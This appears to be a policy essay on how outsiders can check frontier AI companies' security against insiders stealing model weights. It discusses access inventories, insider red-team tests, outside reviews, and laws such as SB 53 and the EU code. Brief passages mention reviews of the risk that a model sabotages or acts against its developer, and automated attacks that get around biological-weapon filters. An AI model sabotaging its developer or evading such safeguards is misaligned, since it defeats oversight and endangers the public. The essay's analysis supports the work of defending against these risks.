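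The original policy was stricter. Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the company now promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. That is a fair criticism of the recommendations on insiders. But Anthropic has set a public target of 1 January 2027 for moving towards the central logs and AI monitoring, which gives outsiders something to check.

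### How many people have access

When Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, it referred to "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". An outsider can't tell from this whether the number is 20 or 500. A company has good reason to keep the names secret, since they would help someone trying to recruit an insider, but publishing the total would reveal very little.

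An outsider should ask how many people have each kind of access, from copying the weights to entering the server rooms. Each total should include staff of partner companies and anyone who can request access. The same totals from a year earlier are also useful. A company that needs several weeks to produce these totals probably doesn't have a working inventory of access, which is a more serious problem than a high number.

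The answers will change as Anthropic builds its own data centres. In October 2026 it added goals for physical security at data centres and for the security of the computing platforms it runs there. Anthropic or its contractors will then directly employ people in some of the same roles as the technicians in the dispute with Habryka, and nobody could argue that those people are outsiders.

### Tests that start with an employee's login

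A company can test for insider theft by giving testers an ordinary employee's laptop, badge and login and asking them to get as close to the weights as they can. The testers should stop at a harmless file that stands in for the weights, so that the test doesn't create another copy. Many security tests start outside the network instead, which reveals little about insiders because they already have access.

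An outsider judging Anthropic would want two such tests. In the first, the testers would have the login of an employee with no access to the weights, the kind of insider ASL-3 is meant to stop. In the second, they would have the login of someone who can request access, and would see whether a colleague approved a poorly justified request. The second test matters more because Anthropic has not claimed that it would pass.

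The outsider should also ask which jobs the testers' logins came from, whether the security team knew about the test, how far the testers got, how long it took anyone to notice and what the company has fixed since. One successful attempt proves there is a weakness, but a few failures prove little. If testers fail ten times out of ten, their true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26%, since at that rate they would fail ten times in a row about once in 20 tries. Thirty failures out of thirty lower this figure to about 10%, provided the attempts are independent and the testers are as good as a real thief.

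In October 2024 Anthropic planned to have outside experts simulate attacks that included insider threats. Version 2.2 of its policy also called for independent testing by renowned experts and for audits of a sample of its controls to see whether they worked. These are good plans, but an outsider needs the results to judge whether the company has done enough.

Anthropic has shown that a company can publish test results without revealing how to carry out an attack. In October 2026 it reported on an automated system that looks for ways around the company's filters against biological weapons. Across 24 combinations of a question and a filter, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 and matched it in the other. It needed one to two days, while the human testers had taken weeks or months. A company could similarly report how many of its testers reached the stand-in file, and from which kinds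 of job.

Real incidents can also provide evidence about a company's controls. According to The Next Web, contractors could use an improperly obtained API key in spring 2026 to access models including Mythos Preview, which ran for about two weeks without filters to block dangerous biological requests. Nothing suggests that the contractors tried to take any weights, so the case shows how well Anthropic tracked its contractors' access but provides little evidence about its controls on the weights.

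An outsider assessing a company's monitoring should ask whom it leaves out. In August 2026 the security blog ai.rud.is (2026) noted that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring of how its staff use AI did not yet cover all employees or all use on sensitive computer clusters. That month Anthropic wrote that it had extended this monitoring to most other forms of internal use of its most advanced agents. If the remaining exceptions include the engineers who maintain the weight servers, monitoring 95% of staff could still miss the people who matter most.

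### Who outside has checked

An outside review is useful here only if the reviewers examined insider threats. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, three researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers part of Anthropic's August report. They explain that their review was relatively lightweight and that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They were examining the risk that an AI model would act against its developer's wishes, so even a favorable review would not have shown whether an engineer could steal the weights.

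Anthropic's own reports can have the same limit. Its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 covers threats caused largely by the model's actions and leaves out cases that depend on people intentionally doing harm.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic must get a full external review of a risk report if the report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request one. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they receive the report with only the redactions the law requires. Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but this checks whether it followed its procedures, not whether they worked, so the company could pass even if nobody had tested its defenses by trying to take the weights.

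Anthropic's staff can check some of its claims. In July 2026 the company stopped giving the completely unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, and now guarantees them to at least 200 employees. This limits how many people could leak sensitive details, but also how many could notice that a security claim is wrong. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation.

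Independent evaluators may soon see more, because Anthropic has committed to embedding them in the company with deeper access to its models and internal information. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such access, including who would pay the evaluators and how they would stay independent. To judge insider risk, the evaluators would need to see the access list, the log of refused requests and the full results of tests that started with an employee's login.

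### What other developers promise

Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly, which makes its aims easier to compare with RAND's benchmarks. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends security roughly in line with SL2 for models that could seriously help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. But SL2, which the company recommends for models with dangerous biological abilities, does not cover insiders. The company also wrote that it might not adopt these measures if other developers did not.

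OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 mostly lists security measures, such as restricting privileged access and commissioning independent audits. Outsiders can check whether these measures exist, but still have to ask which employees they are meant to stop. OpenAI has since told Reuters that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, but this does not give outsiders a standard they could test.

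xAI has said much less. In its August 2025 risk framework, it stated that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. An engineer acting alone is a non-state actor, so the claim might cover even one with full access to the weights. If it does, it is a stronger claim than Anthropic's, but xAI gave outsiders little evidence with which to judge it.

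Published estimates of where companies stand on RAND's scale are not very firm. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues, puts a fictional leading company at SL2 in early 2026, still working on protection against insiders and top criminal groups. This is an informed guess about a typical company, not the result of an inspection. RAND's judgement that nobody could yet achieve SL5 has a better basis, but it dates from 2024 and doesn't place any company at a particular level. A company's place on the scale would be much more certain if an independent team had tested it against the SL3 benchmark, including the parts about insiders.

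### Standards and laws

RAND has described four ways to organise such checks. In one, the government sets and enforces security standards for AI developers. This is the only one of the four that a developer could not avoid. An inspector could demand the access list and order a test. But the government would first have to hire people who understand both AI systems and insider threats, and AI companies are trying to hire the same people.

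The government could also authorise models for use by federal agencies, much as its FedRAMP programme already does for cloud services. This would give companies that want government contracts a reason to improve their security. But the authorisation would have to cover every copy of the weights. If it covered only the systems that serve the agencies, a researcher could still take the same weights from a less secure server elsewhere in the company.

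Industry certification could start sooner because it wouldn't need a new law. Independent auditors would check companies against a shared standard, and clients and insurers could insist on a certificate. However, companies usually pay their own auditors, and an auditor who fails too many of them may lose customers. The fourth option is self-regulation with government help. Companies set their own rules, while the government shares intelligence about threats and helps with vetting and testing. This option is the cheapest to set up and gives companies information they couldn't get on their own, but a company could still ignore insider risk.

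Some laws already cover part of the problem. GovAI writes that company frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Under SB 53, large developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties". They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This matters because staff may have access to versions with fewer safeguards than the public gets.

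SB 53 does not specify how strongly a company must protect its weights. Its reporting rules also count a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If an employee copied the weights and nobody had yet been harmed, this rule would not require the company to tell the state, even though a warning would be most useful at that point.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about insiders. Companies can follow it to show compliance with the AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories must specify which attackers their security should stop, including insiders. The code's security measures include background checks on people who could get access to unreleased weights. The code does not specify how much access the insiders to be stopped might already have, so a company could still try to make a distinction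 like Anthropic's.

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed principles for US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. The evaluators could check controls against insider threats, but only if the law gave them access to security records as well as to the models.

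### The case against binding rules

Security is expensive, and binding rules could be hardest on small companies. In 2025 Anthropic expected that meeting ASL-3 would require 5% to 10% of its employees to work on security or closely related work. That share would be 100 to 200 people at a company of 2,000, but only two to four at a start-up of 40, too few to run a response team around the clock, vet new colleagues and prepare for an audit at the same time. Lawmakers could limit the rules to developers of the most capable models, as Anthropic recommends, but a small company can train a dangerous model too.

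Rules also take time to write and can soon be out of date. A rule from 2023 that limited how many people could access the weights might not have mentioned AI agents, which by 2026 worked with employees' permissions. Anthropic's experience supports this objection. The company stopped specifying lists of controls for future models because it found them too rigid, and Karnofsky came to think the 2025 policy had probably been too detailed. Both have an interest in flexible rules, but they also have experience working with the rigid ones.

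A company can satisfy a checklist and still be easy to steal from. An auditor can confirm that two people approve each request for the weights without discovering that the second person always says yes. The security team may then spend its time documenting the approvals instead of testing them. If the checklist leaves out a forgotten backup, the company may never look for it.

During his dispute with Anthropic, Habryka raised a more unusual doubt about whether better security at AI companies would be good for the world. If rivals can steal a model, a company has less reason to spend billions racing to build it, and a government worried about a secret model could steal it to find out what it can do. But weak security would give the most dangerous models to the best thieves, who have no duty to share what they learn. An inspector with legal access could give a government the same information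 without creating another copy.

The strong objections to checklists apply much less to a law about disclosure and testing. Such a law could require a company to publish which insiders it claims to stop and to tell an auditor how many people have each kind of access. Once a year, outside testers would start with employees' logins and try to reach a stand-in for the weights. The company would also have to report any theft of weights to the government within days, even if no one had been hurt. It could choose its own controls and replace them whenever it found better ones.

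Even these duties carry a security risk, because a detailed account of how testers reached the weights would be very useful to a thief. A regulator that collected such accounts from every leading developer would become a target, and its staff would be insiders too. It could lower this risk by reading the full accounts at the companies' premises and keeping only the conclusions.
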